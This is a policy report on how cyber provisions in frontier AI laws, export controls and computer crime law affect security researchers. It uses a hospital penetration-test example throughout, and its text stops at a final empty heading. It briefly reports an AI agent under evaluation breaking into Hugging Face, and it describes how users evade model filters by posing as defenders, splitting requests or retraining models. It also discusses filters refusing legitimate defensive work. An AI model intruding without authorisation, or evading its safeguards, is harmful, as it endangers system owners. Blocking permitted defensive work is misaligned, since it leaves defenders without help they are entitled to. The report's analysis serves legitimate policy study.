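# Security researchers' objections to cyber provisions in frontier AI laws

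## How a cyber trigger works and why defenders care

Frontier AI laws put duties on the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. In August 2026 disclose.io, which campaigns for the legal protection of security researchers, counted ten such measures in seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. Four were already law. Most of the ten list cyberattack among the dangers a company must plan for. A *cyber trigger* is a provision that puts a duty on an AI developer because of what a model can do, does, or helps others do in attacks on computers.

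Security researchers look for flaws in software and computer systems so that somebody can fix them, and some now use AI models to do this. Researchers and their advocates object that a company with a legal duty to keep its model from helping attackers may also keep it from helping defenders, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. None of the ten measures makes a researcher liable for anything.

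### What a tester and an intruder have in common

Suppose a hospital hires a tester to attack its patient portal, the website where patients read their laboratory results. This is a *penetration test*, an attack on a system with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Practitioners call the permission *authorisation*, and it usually comes with a written scope, which might limit the tester to certain servers and a two-week period and forbid anything that touches the infusion pumps.

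The tester first maps which of the hospital's machines can be reached from the internet and what software they run. She then logs in as a dummy patient, opens a laboratory result and notices that the web address ends in a number. When she changes the last digit, a second dummy patient's result appears. The portal has a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. Next she writes an *exploit*, which is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. Hers is a dozen lines of code that request a result by its number. It fetches only one dummy record, which is enough to convince the hospital's engineers that the flaw is real. Such a minimal exploit is called a *proof of concept*. She sends it in with her report, the engineers repair the portal, and she runs the code again to confirm that it no longer works.

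An intruder would map the same machines as the tester, find the same flaw and write nearly the same dozen lines of code. He would then need about a minute to make the code try every number in turn and save what it found. Until he made that change, there would be no technical difference between his work and the tester's. The tester has a signed letter authorizing the test, but it is in the hospital's files and doesn't show up in the code or the portal.

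Useful testing is sometimes done without the owner's authorisation. A patient might find the same flaw by accident, check it on a relative's account with the relative's consent, and tell the hospital. The hospital did not authorise this, but it is *good-faith security research*, which means testing to find and fix flaws in a way meant to avoid harm. In a 2022 press release, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, the U.S. Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge such research. Under the department's definition, the researcher must gain access solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harm to anyone, and use the findings primarily to make such systems or their users safer. Someone who finds the flaw and then demands money for silence does not qualify. Authorisation depends on the owner's consent and good faith on the researcher's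 purpose and care, and both are hard to judge from a request for help with a dozen lines of code.

### Four kinds of trigger

Legislators have tied duties to cyberattack in four ways.

| Kind of trigger | What sets off the duty | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model is able to do, whether or not anyone has come to harm | Weeks before release, a company's own tests show a new model breaking into well-defended networks. |
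| Harm | Damage of a stated size, done or foreseeable | A model gives a gang the exact steps for shutting down a regional power grid. |
| Autonomous conduct | What a model does with nobody supervising it | An AI agent, a model that acts on computers by itself, breaks into a supplier's network overnight to finish its task. |
| Reportable incident | An event that the developer must tell the authorities about | A developer learns on Monday that its model caused a deadly blackout and has until Thursday to report it. |

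The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, contained the clearest harm trigger. Its list of "critical harms" included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The harm would have counted whether the model carried out the attack itself or gave a person "precise instructions" for it.

SB 53 nests one kind of trigger inside another. The act, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to explain how it judges whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", which is a capability trigger. But it defines catastrophic risk by harm, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. For cyberattacks it adds a test of autonomy, covering only conduct "with no meaningful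 human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The clause therefore excludes a person who directs an attack with a model's help, as well as a tester who directs a penetration test.

The duty to report is narrower. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it in California, and within 72 hours under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A cyberattack counts as such an incident mainly when the catastrophic harm has already happened, or when a model out of control has killed or injured someone. If the agent in the table cost the supplier $3 million and hurt nobody, the attack would meet neither condition.

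### From statute to filter

None of these texts mentions the hospital's tester. disclose.io describes several steps by which they might still affect her, but the steps don't all have the same kind of support.

Under SB 53, a cyber trigger begins with a *safety framework*, a document that a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with. It describes how the developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The act defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must address cyberattacks because the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes them.

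Once a developer tracks a risk, it needs to mitigate it. The act requires the developer to describe how it applies mitigations "based on the results of assessments", but doesn't name any. As disclose.io points out, no statute orders a filter on what users type. Companies choose their own mitigations, and *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual ones. The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers train models to refuse some requests. They run classifiers, which are smaller programs or second models that read requests and answers and can block them. They also watch accounts for suspicious patterns and release the strongest abilities to checked users first. A *refusal* is a decision not to help with a request, whether it comes from the model or from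 a filter around it.

Filters cannot tell whether a user is authorised to test a system. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), voluntary draft guidance from the US standards agency, says in a passage quoted by disclose.io that research and misuse may look alike without further context. The Frontier Model Forum calls detecting malicious intent in this field "very difficult", an admission that carries some weight because its members built the filters. The Forum's example of a pattern worth flagging is a user who sends many queries within an hour about increasingly specific exploit techniques, which the hospital's tester would also do in the course of normal work.

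The remaining claim, which disclose.io labels an inference, is that the law makes a developer stricter than it would otherwise be. The reasoning is that a documented duty gives a company one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request. Most of the bills also give it no reason to ask about authorisation first. But companies were refusing requests for offensive help before anyone drafted the bills, so refusals alone don't show what effect the law has.

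The cyber clause in California's SB 53 concerns models that attack without supervision. A filter that blocks a human tester addresses a different risk, that a model will give an unskilled person an expert's abilities. Companies included that risk in their frameworks themselves. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' thresholds typically cover both help to non-experts and autonomous attacks. To that extent, company policy is what blocks testers, and it would still do so if SB 53 were repealed.

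However, the developer must comply with its framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. In New York, a large developer that violates its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. A safeguard that a company adopted voluntarily can therefore become an obligation, and relaxing it may leave a public record. A developer could argue that the statutory framework covers only catastrophic risks, not its policy on everyday exploit questions. The wording leaves room for that argument, but a cautious legal department may prefer not to test it.

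### The objections and the main reply

Security researchers repeatedly raise four complaints. Defenders lose tools, sometimes during an emergency. The definitions are vague about what counts as an attack. Attackers gain an advantage because they can use unrestricted models. Independent researchers can't get access when it depends on institutional credentials.

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked them, disclose.io reports, and they finished the work on an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Nobody disputes that the staff were authorised to do this, since they were examining an attack on their own systems. The case shows that filters can obstruct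 defence. It doesn't show what SB 53 contributed, because although the law had been in force for half a year, the companies' filters predate it.

One complaint is that the cyber provisions are vague. SB 53 defines "deploy", "model weight" and "property" but not "cyberattack", and the New York act doesn't define "cyberattack" either. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) does define it, and its definition requires access without authorisation or beyond what the owner granted.

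Testimony from the AI companies' side supports part of the premise that attackers have an advantage. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), speaking as head of the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee that some developers copy the abilities of leading models by training on their outputs, and that the safeguards do not carry over. Once someone releases such a copy openly, attackers can use it without facing refusals. He proposed acting against the copying and setting up programmes that give defenders strong models first. A researcher could conclude from his premise that filters on commercial models mostly hinder people who obey the rules, but that goes too far if many attackers are unskilled or lazy and use whichever commercial model is most convenient. Meserole also described relatively unsophisticated criminals who already profit from AI-written ransomware.

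The programmes he mentioned are forms of *vetted access*, in which a developer gives checked users a model with fewer cyber restrictions. They would help the hospital's tester if she works for a known firm. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that smaller organisations may lose access if they lack the staff to meet strict vetting requirements. It adds that applicants can fabricate credentials and that manual checks are hard to scale. These problems give developers a reason to favour applicants backed by an institution.

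Supporters of the laws reply that the thresholds of fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage are far above anything that happens in a penetration test, and that a flaw in a patient portal is not a catastrophic risk under any of these statutes. disclose.io fully agrees, but answers that companies restrict the abilities that could in theory lead to such damage before any occurs. The companies' own thresholds support this. OpenAI's "High" level, as the Frontier Model Forum lists it, can begin when a model automates "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which describes a good deal of ordinary testing and requires no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

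So the reply refutes the claim that the laws cover everyday security research. Whether companies restrict that research anyway when they comply depends on how they behave. Researchers have measured how often models refuse defenders' requests, but a refusal rate alone does not show whether a statute or a company's own caution caused the refusals.

### Who speaks for the researchers

Few working testers write to legislatures, and the bodies that write on their behalf have their own interests. Of the four groups most often heard, disclose.io has the aims closest to those of individual researchers. It has spent years urging organisations to publish policies that tell outsiders how to report a flaw. It also seeks a *safe harbour* for researchers, which is a rule that protects specified conduct from liability or restriction.

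HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders for the flaws they report, and sells penetration tests. Its income depends on a large supply of people who can test lawfully and with good tools, so it has a commercial reason to want what researchers want, at least on this subject.

The Hacking Policy Council works under the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a policy organisation in Washington. Its stated goals include preventing new legal restrictions on security research, penetration testing and adversarial testing of AI systems, and creating a more favourable "business environment" for such work. Its advisers include Ilona Cohen, who has served as HackerOne's chief legal officer, and Casey Ellis, who founded the rival bounty company Bugcrowd and co-founded disclose.io. Because of these ties, agreement among these three bodies should not be treated as three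 independent opinions.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights charity funded mainly by donations, approaches the subject as a civil liberties issue and has long given researchers legal help. It usually objects to the breadth of computer crime law. When the Justice Department announced its charging policy, SC Media published a statement from Andrew Crocker, an EFF lawyer, who objected to the word "solely" in the definition of good faith. He argued that it cast doubt on researchers who also want payment or recognition. Bounty hunters want both, but most of them have the owner's permission through the rules of the programme they join, so the difficulty falls mainly on people who test without an invitation and hope for a reward afterwards.

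## Export controls and computer crime law before the AI bills, 2013 to 2022

Security researchers made many of their current objections to AI laws a decade earlier about export controls, and they have made them about computer crime statutes for even longer. Governments rewrote the export rules in response. The revised rules are the best available evidence of how such problems can be fixed and what the fixes leave out.

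### How "intrusion software" reached the control lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among states (41 in 2015) to control exports of arms and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The members agree on changes to common lists each December, and each state then writes the lists into its own law. In December 2013 they added entries based on a new term, "intrusion software". They were aiming at companies such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team, whose spyware had been found on the devices of dissidents and journalists.

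The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) defines "intrusion software" by two requirements. The software must avoid detection by monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or defeat "protective countermeasures", which are techniques for keeping code running safely. It must also either extract or change data, or perform "the modification of the standard execution path of a program or process" so that instructions from outside can run.

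The dozen lines of code that the hospital's tester wrote would probably fall outside the definition, because they only change a number in a web address and defeat no listed countermeasure. If she had found a memory flaw in the server software behind the portal, the result would be different. Modern systems shuffle where a program's parts sit in memory so that an attacker cannot predict their locations, and the definition names this shuffling as a protective countermeasure. To prove that the flaw was real, she would need an exploit that got around the shuffling and then made the server run her own instructions. That exploit would meet both parts of the definition, regardless of her purpose or the hospital's consent.

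The lists controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology required to develop it, but not intrusion software itself. The bureau read the first group to include penetration testing products that use intrusion software to find vulnerabilities. It read the second to include "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, so a tester's private notes on how to make an exploit work were covered.

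The definition does exclude some tools by type, including debuggers and software for reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Researchers use these tools to find flaws in programs. The exclusions do not cover the next step, which is showing that someone could exploit a flaw.

### The American proposal of May 2015

The European Union had adopted the 2013 changes in October 2014, as Export Law Blog's *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules* (2015) noted, and European researchers had protested comparatively little. The American version was stricter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, proposed to require a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions other than for exports to or on behalf of the US government. Many of the products had until then been exported under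 a licence exception for encryption, which the proposal would have ended for them.

The outcome of an application would have depended on who was to receive the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security promised favourable review for most American companies and subsidiaries abroad, for government users in four allied countries, and for "foreign commercial partners" in a listed group of countries. It would judge everyone else case by case. A foreign commercial partner had to be under contract to the American company, but a researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign manufacturer's router usually has no contract with the manufacturer.

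The proposal also set a policy of presumptive denial for items with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the maker has not yet had a chance to repair, as is true of every flaw when a researcher first discovers it. Read literally, the policy was strictest on tools for demonstrating the flaws that vendors most need to know about.

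American export law made the problem worse in two other ways. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so an engineer could have needed a licence to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. The rules also exclude published information, so a researcher might have needed a licence to explain an exploit technique privately to a foreign vendor, but not to post it online where attackers could read it too.

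The bureau said it did not know what the rule's impact would be, and asked whether it would harm legitimate vulnerability research. It received nearly 300 comments, and companies supplied much of the detail. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences to cover emails, bug reports and chat messages about vulnerabilities. The bureau had estimated that each application would take 58 minutes to fill in. The law firm Steptoe thought the burden on companies could become prohibitive, and ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* listed stricter licensing and narrower exceptions among the effects. Both firms advise exporters, and they described the burdens on exporters. Independent researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also objected. People working alone had a more basic difficulty, because they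 had no legal department to tell them whether an email needed a licence.

### Which harms happened

The 2015 proposal never took effect, so most of the harm that commenters attributed to it was a forecast. The best-documented case of actual harm comes from Japan, which had already put the 2013 controls into its own law. Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers, ran Pwn2Own, a contest that pays competitors for breaking into phones and browsers. In 2015 it withdrew from the mobile edition planned for Tokyo that November, citing the difficulty of obtaining licences in real time in Wassenaar countries. The controls did not make the event impossible, since it returned to Tokyo in 2016 under a new owner, before Wassenaar's members had written any exemption for disclosure.

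In 2015, a student at Northumbria University in Britain left exploit code out of his published dissertation, partly because of the Wassenaar controls. He probably could have published it, since the controls do not cover material in the public domain. Critics now attribute a similar harm to AI laws, in which cautious people give up things the law permits.

There is less evidence for the most serious allegation, that licensing would delay the repair of flaws by holding up reports sent across borders. Commenters explained convincingly how the American rule would cause delays, but they were mostly predicting its effects and could not point to systems that had stayed unrepaired because of it.

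### The repairs of 2017 and 2021

In March 2016 the Commerce Department announced that it would renegotiate with the other Wassenaar members. The American delegation included security specialists, among them Katie Moussouris, who had created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. In December 2017 the members agreed on two exemptions from the control on technology.

The exemption for vulnerability disclosure covers identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, and analysing it with them. The exemption for incident response covers exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people who have to deal with it. A researcher in Boston could now explain an exploit technique to a vendor in Berlin without a licence, whether or not they had a contract. Members also narrowed the control on tools. It had covered anything designed for the "operation"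 of intrusion software or "communication with" it, but now referred to "command and control" instead, and it excluded products that only deliver software updates with the owner's authorisation.

Both exemptions require a recipient who intends to fix something. Selling a technique to a broker who resells it to intelligence agencies does not qualify. On a plain reading, a private course that teaches foreign testers to write exploits does not qualify either, even if all its students are defenders. The exemptions cover only know-how, so a commercial penetration testing product that commands intrusion software on a target stayed on the list.

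The United States dealt with the products in an interim rule that the bureau published in October 2021 and that took effect in March 2022. It adopted the 2017 wording and added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The exception lifts the licence requirement for most of the world and restores it for particular recipients:

| Recipient or use | Does the 2021 exception apply? |
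|---|---|
| A private testing firm in Germany | Yes |
| Anyone in Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria | No |
| A government body in a listed country of concern, such as China, Russia or Saudi Arabia | No, with a few narrow allowances |
| A private firm in China or Russia | Only for certain users, such as banks, insurers, hospitals and American subsidiaries, or for disclosure and incident response |
| Any recipient, if the exporter has reason to know of planned use against a system without its owner's authorisation | No |

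For ordinary testers, the rule was a great improvement on the 2015 proposal, but they still had to find out who they were dealing with. Microsoft objected that having to check whether a person was acting for a government would hamper cross-border cooperation, but the bureau kept the requirement in its final version of May 2022. Repairing the 2013 text had taken more than eight years, and the repaired rule still relied on people being able to tell a government body from a private one in a foreign country.

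### American computer crime and copyright law

Export rules matter to a researcher who sends something abroad, but computer crime law applies as soon as she touches someone else's machine. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or who "exceeds authorized access". The hospital's tester has a signed letter that protects her as long as she keeps to its scope, but the patient who checks the portal flaw on a relative's account has no such letter from the hospital.

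In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as exceeding authorised access. A Georgia police officer had searched a licence plate database in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a bad reason. The decision protects researchers who break a website's terms of service while looking at things they are allowed to see, but not those who get into closed parts of a system, even for a good reason.

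The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith research fills some of that gap, but it is weaker than a statute. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* quotes the department's statement that the policy creates no right enforceable in court. A later administration can withdraw the policy, and it does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue under the act's civil provisions.

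Security researchers also risk breaking copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works, including the software in a car or a pacemaker. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and one for good-faith security research has existed since 2015. At first it covered only certain kinds of device and excluded research that broke any other law. Later versions dropped both limits, but the current exemption explicitly provides no defence under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It therefore helps a researcher who takes apart a pacemaker she has bought, but not one who tests a hospital's server.

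The current exemption runs to October 2027, and the Copyright Office has begun the next review. It has received four petitions to renew the exemption, according to disclose.io's weekly bulletin, *Policy Pulse* (2026). One is from the academic security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, and the others are from the computer scientist Michael A. Specter, the Software Freedom Conservancy (a charity), and MEMA (a trade association of vehicle suppliers). In early September 2026, three weeks before comments closed, nobody had filed an opposition, and *Policy Pulse* predicted an easy renewal.

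### Britain's missing defence

Knowingly accessing a program or data without permission is an offence in itself under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, and good motives are no defence. A much more serious offence, in section 3ZA, requires serious damage or a significant risk of it, together with intent or recklessness. Poireault (2026) reported in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* that prosecutors had secured only two sets of convictions under that section by July 2026, the more recent against two young men who had attacked London's transport authority.

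Parliament has considered a statutory defence for researchers several times. Members of the House of Lords proposed one as an amendment to a data bill and then withdrew it, according to Computer Weekly's *Latest attempt to override UK's outdated hacking law stalls*. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised that the government would introduce one. The CyberUp Campaign, an industry campaign to reform the Computer Misuse Act, reports in *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill* that two MPs proposed clauses in February 2026 that would have required ministers to review the act, one of them specifically to consider a defence, and withdrew them after ministers gave assurances.

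The King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's legislative programme, placed the reform in a planned National Security Bill. The government's stated aim for security professionals was to "better enable them to secure computer systems" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). A week later, people briefed on the plan told The Record that the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). Researchers would have to stop after identifying a vulnerability, without confirming that it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, about 300 people in a sector that employs nearly 70,000, and they would have to do the work in person.

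The plan would not help the patient who found the flaw in the hospital portal. Changing a digit in an address is not scanning, and checking the result on a relative's account counts as confirming the flaw, which the plan rules out. Officials had also not addressed whether an accredited person who has an AI agent do the scanning is still doing the work in person.

The account relies largely on unnamed sources, but Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the British government, criticised the plan publicly, saying that researchers had hoped for a safe harbour and that tying protection to certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act". In its reply to The Record, the Home Office did not dispute the details. It said that the bill would balance legitimate research against national security and that officials were still refining the proposal.

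The same reform would create Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would let the authorities restrict what a suspected hacker may do before there is enough evidence to prosecute. Paul Foster of the National Crime Agency told reporters that the orders were due in late 2027 or early 2028. He wants them for offenders like one of the two in the transport case, who was 17 when the police arrested him and twice broke his bail conditions. It is unclear whether a defence that applies at trial would protect a researcher from such an order, since the authorities could obtain one without a trial.

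A more cautious proposal in the Lords, Amendment 164 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would have required ministers to report within 12 months on whether researchers need a defence. Peers from two parties and the crossbenches sponsored it, but the committee had not reached it after two sittings in early September, according to *Policy Pulse*. On 16 November the bill was still eight days from a major vote, according to Martin (2026) in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. Even if peers had adopted the amendment, it would have left the offence unchanged. Portugal has gone further and protects research in the public interest on certain conditions. One condition, Computer Weekly reported, is that researchers delete, within 10 days of the flaw being fixed, any data they obtained.

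### Four ways of drawing the line

These disputes produced four tests for separating a defender from an attacker, and drafters of AI laws have the same four to choose from.

Under the American and British computer crime statutes, liability depends on whether the owner consented, and Connecticut's AI act of 2026 uses the same criterion in its definition of a cyberattack. Owners can put their consent in writing before a test, with a scope that a court can read afterwards. But the rule fails people who find flaws without an invitation. In the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Protect Good Faith Security Research Globally in Proposed UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024), 124 signatories argued that nobody can ask in advance for permission to discover an unknown flaw. That overstates the difficulty, since bug bounty programmes give permission to search for unknown flaws, though many owners run no such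 programme.

The Justice Department's policy and the copyright exemption protect research based on its purpose, and the signatories of the UN statement wanted the treaty to require an intent to damage, defraud or harm. A purpose test can cover a patient who reports a flaw in a portal without having been invited to test it. But purpose has to be inferred, often after the event, and a thief who is caught early can claim to have been doing research. The British government reportedly fears this. Industry groups answer that countries with more generous rules have reported no trouble prosecuting criminals.

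The 2021 export rule depends mainly on who receives the tool, and the United States returned to this kind of control in 2026 with an order on Anthropic's AI models. A seller can check a customer before supplying a tool, but can't check a purpose that becomes clear only when the tool is used. Such checks favour people with an employer, a certificate or the right passport. The British accreditation plan has the same fault, although it selects whom to protect rather than whom to supply. By the government's own figures, it would exclude more than 99 per cent of the sector.

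The 2013 Wassenaar entries classify software by what it does, so an exporter can settle a product's status once, from its design, without investigating each buyer. But defenders need working exploits too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation made a related point about the UN draft treaty, which punished making or obtaining tools only if the person meant to commit one of its other offences. If those offences are broad enough to include uninvited testing, a researcher who downloads a tool for that purpose has the forbidden intent.

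## The 2023 executive order and NIST's draft guidance

In 2023 the United States classified AI models by what they can do, much as Wassenaar's members had classified intrusion software ten years earlier. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* required companies to tell the government about "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping with weapons of mass destruction, evading human control, and "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many different targets.

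### A definition that also fits a scanner

Without the word "offensive", the clause would describe a defender's scanner. Suppose a company that owns forty hospitals runs a nightly tool that looks for portals with the flaw the tester found and confirms the flaw by fetching a dummy record from each one. The tool automatically finds and exploits vulnerabilities on many systems that criminals would also like to attack. The clause does not depend on who owns the systems or whether the owner agreed. The word "offensive" does not clearly exclude the hospitals' scans, because it describes how someone uses a model, and the order classified models by ability, before anyone had used them.

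The government wanted the same ability for itself, so another section of the order required the Defense and Homeland Security departments each to complete, within 180 days, a pilot project using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in critical government software and networks.

The order's definition included models whose safeguards blocked users from the dangerous abilities, so a developer could not escape it by training its model to refuse. In annotations published by the think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre explained that anyone able to retrain a model could often remove such safeguards for a few hundred dollars. The clause had a useful side effect for defenders, because adding a filter did not change a model's legal status and the definition therefore gave companies no reason to add one.

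### A duty to report

The order required companies to report on their models but not to restrict them. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the finished model's files, how they protected those files, and the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers act as adversaries to find a system's flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, the report had to include any results on "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits", along with the safety measures the company had taken.

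In practice the duty depended on computing power. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that SB 53 later used. Models trained mainly on biological data had a lower threshold. The order also used computing power in its rule for cloud companies, which were to report foreign customers who trained models with abilities useful for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". It presumed that any model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a large enough cluster of machines had those abilities, so nobody had to check whether it did.

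In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had written the 2015 proposal on intrusion software, proposed a standing version of the reporting duty in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would have had to report any training run above the threshold that it planned to conduct in the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions on topics including red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies, all of them well resourced, and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

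The rule was far milder for security researchers than the 2015 proposal, which might have required a licence for a private email about an exploit. Neither a researcher who used somebody else's model nor a small firm that built a scanner on one would have had to file anything. The rule drew criticism on other grounds. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to its computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank.

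President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction that the proposed rule was meant to carry out. By then the drafters of California's SB 1047 had already borrowed from its wording. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some similar tasks returned in June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, which expands government oversight of advanced models but keeps it voluntary. The newer order also tells the Justice Department to prioritize AI-facilitated crimes under several statutes, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute covered by the department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith research.

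### Testing AI and testing with AI

Security researchers test AI models and also use them to test other systems. For example, a researcher might try to make a hospital's chatbot reveal another patient's records, or a hospital's tester might ask a model to help with a dozen lines of code for testing the hospital's portal. A developer can authorise tests of its own model. The hospital authorises tests of its portal, but the developer still decides whether its model will help with them.

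The security bodies that answered NIST in early 2024 wrote mainly about AI as a target of attack. The order told NIST to produce guidelines for red-teaming AI models, and NIST (2023) asked the public for information by 2 February 2024. The Hacking Policy Council devoted its comments to AI testing and red-teaming. It called testing a key safeguard against poor security, bias and inaccuracy, but said it should be only one part of a programme that also includes risk assessment and incident response plans. *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role* (Mitchell, 2024) reports that the council also separated security testing from other testing. The distinction matters because checking whether an attacker can steal data through a chatbot requires different skills, and carries different legal risks, from checking whether its answers are biased.

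HackerOne (2024) answered the same request and, like many of the council's members, stood to gain business from federal guidance that encouraged red-teaming.

In its commentary on the order, the council's parent organisation, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, called for protecting good-faith "AI guardrail hacking", which means getting past a model's safety rules to show that they fail. This proposal also concerns AI as a target. The center says the council later asked NIST, in comments on its Cyber AI Profile, to distinguish clearly between categories of AI-related risk.

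These bodies wanted people to be able to probe AI systems without being sued or banned. Asking developers to let defenders use AI against other systems is a separate request, and a government could grant the first in full without helping the hospital's tester.

### How NIST estimates cyber risk

NIST released two drafts of its voluntary guidance, AI 800-1. The first, from July 2024, listed automated attacks among the risks developers should consider but contained no separate advice on them. The second appeared on 15 January 2025, five days before the order's revocation, and included a twelve-page appendix on cyber misuse.

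In the appendix, NIST describes three ways a model could increase attacks. It could save attackers time, raise their success rate, or let less skilled people take part. In NIST's example of the first, a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's working time, so the attacker can fit in 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as many attacks. If harm rises in proportion, the model adds risk equal to 0.25 times the harm such attacks already do. NIST warns that the true relationship is unlikely to be so simple. Each extra target may be harder to break into than the last, which would lower the figure, or quicker attacks may attract more attackers, which would raise it.

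The hospital's tester could also save a fifth of her time and so examine a quarter more portals, but the calculation leaves out that benefit. Elsewhere, NIST tells developers to consider the costs and benefits of their mitigations, and it calls for more study of how far defensive uses can counteract offensive ones. A developer that relied on the worked example alone would still miss the benefit to defenders.

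NIST also distinguishes common web vulnerabilities from flaws in hardened software such as operating systems and firewalls, which are much harder to find and do more damage. It intends the distinction to help developers design tests of a model's abilities, but they could also use it to decide what their filters should block. That would help ordinary testers, because models could still assist with simple flaws like the one in the patient portal.

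### The mitigations and their limits

The appendix does not offer a reliable way to tell research from misuse. NIST suggests that developers watch public sources and set up reporting channels, which may supply some of the missing context. NIST then discusses the main mitigations and acknowledges a weakness in each.

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, or put a filter in front of it. NIST points out that an attacker may pose as a programmer who wants to find flaws in his own code and fix them. Honest programmers send the same request every day. An attacker can also ask for harmless pieces of code separately and combine them. NIST accepts that developers may be unable to stop all such requests without blocking some legitimate ones, and recommends combining refusals with other measures.

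Requiring accounts lets a developer review a user's behaviour over weeks instead of judging one message at a time. That should help against someone who splits an attack across messages. It helps less with the hospital's tester, who spends weeks mapping systems and writing exploits, and NIST expects it to be similarly hard to tell misuse from security research through monitoring.

In a staged release, verified organisations and developers get a powerful model first and can fix flaws before attackers can look for them. NIST concedes that defenders may not use the head start. Organisations adopt new tools slowly and install patches late, and many old systems can no longer receive patches.

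NIST does not discuss who would be left out. Its appendix on chemical and biological risks sketches tiers of access, with identity checks for some capabilities and proof of institutional affiliation for more dangerous ones. The cyber appendix has no such scheme and does not explain how someone working alone would become "verified". *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* makes this omission its main criticism of the guidance, arguing that monitored accounts and staged releases affect independent researchers first.

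NIST also suggests changing a model's output to make it less useful to attackers. Its example is a visible mark on AI-generated video of a real person, which would make the video less convincing in a fraud. This avoids having to judge the user's intent, but it is hard to see an equivalent for exploits, which have to work for a tester to prove anything with them.

Both drafts recommend a safe harbour. A developer would publish rules for reporting flaws in its models, and promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers who follow those rules and not to restrict their accounts. NIST also suggests giving vetted researchers versions with fewer safeguards, so that they can red-team the model. This is close to what the security bodies had asked for, and it likewise covers only people who study the model or report flaws in it. The promise would therefore not stop a developer from suspending the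 hospital tester's account over her requests for exploit code.

### Who commented, and what changed

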